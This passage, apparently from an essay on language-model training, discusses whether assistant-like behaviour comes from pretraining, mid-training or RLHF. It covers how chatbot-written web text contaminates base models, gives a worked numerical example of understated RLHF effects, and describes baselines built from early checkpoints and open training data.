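Part of the disagreement over elicitation is about whether mid-training counts as pretraining or post-training. Lambert counts it as post-training. For most of their experiments, Vergara-Browne and colleagues took each model from the end of its first training stage, before the later material. Qi and colleagues found that mathematical text raised the score after identical SFT from 6% to 21%. Anyone who counts that text as pretraining will say that the ability came from pretraining, but under Lambert's definition it came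 from post-training.

Text written by chatbots is a second source of contamination. People have posted a great deal of it on the web since late 2022, and new models are trained on it. Some of the refusals that Kissane and colleagues saw in base models may come from this text. It also complicates the prompting test, because a recent base model that becomes a good assistant after three examples may be imitating the many ChatGPT transcripts in its training data. Its helpful behavior would then be a product of RLHF on another company's model.

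Contamination of this kind makes RLHF's effect look too small. Suppose a model trained only on text from before chatbots would use lists in 5% of its answers. Chatbot text and mid-training raise that to 25%, and post-training raises it to 45%. Comparing the final model with the released base model would show a rise of 20 points, half of the full 40-point change.

A developer who has the early checkpoints can use the one from the end of the first training stage as the baseline, which excludes the effects of mid-training but not of chatbot text already on the web. The makers of some open models, such as Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, publish the training data, so anyone can search it for instructions, refusals and benchmark questions. Tests written after the data was collected, like AIME 2025, rule out memorised answers. Outsiders usually have neither the early checkpoints nor the data for closed models,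 so they can't tell how much these models already behaved like assistants before RLHF.
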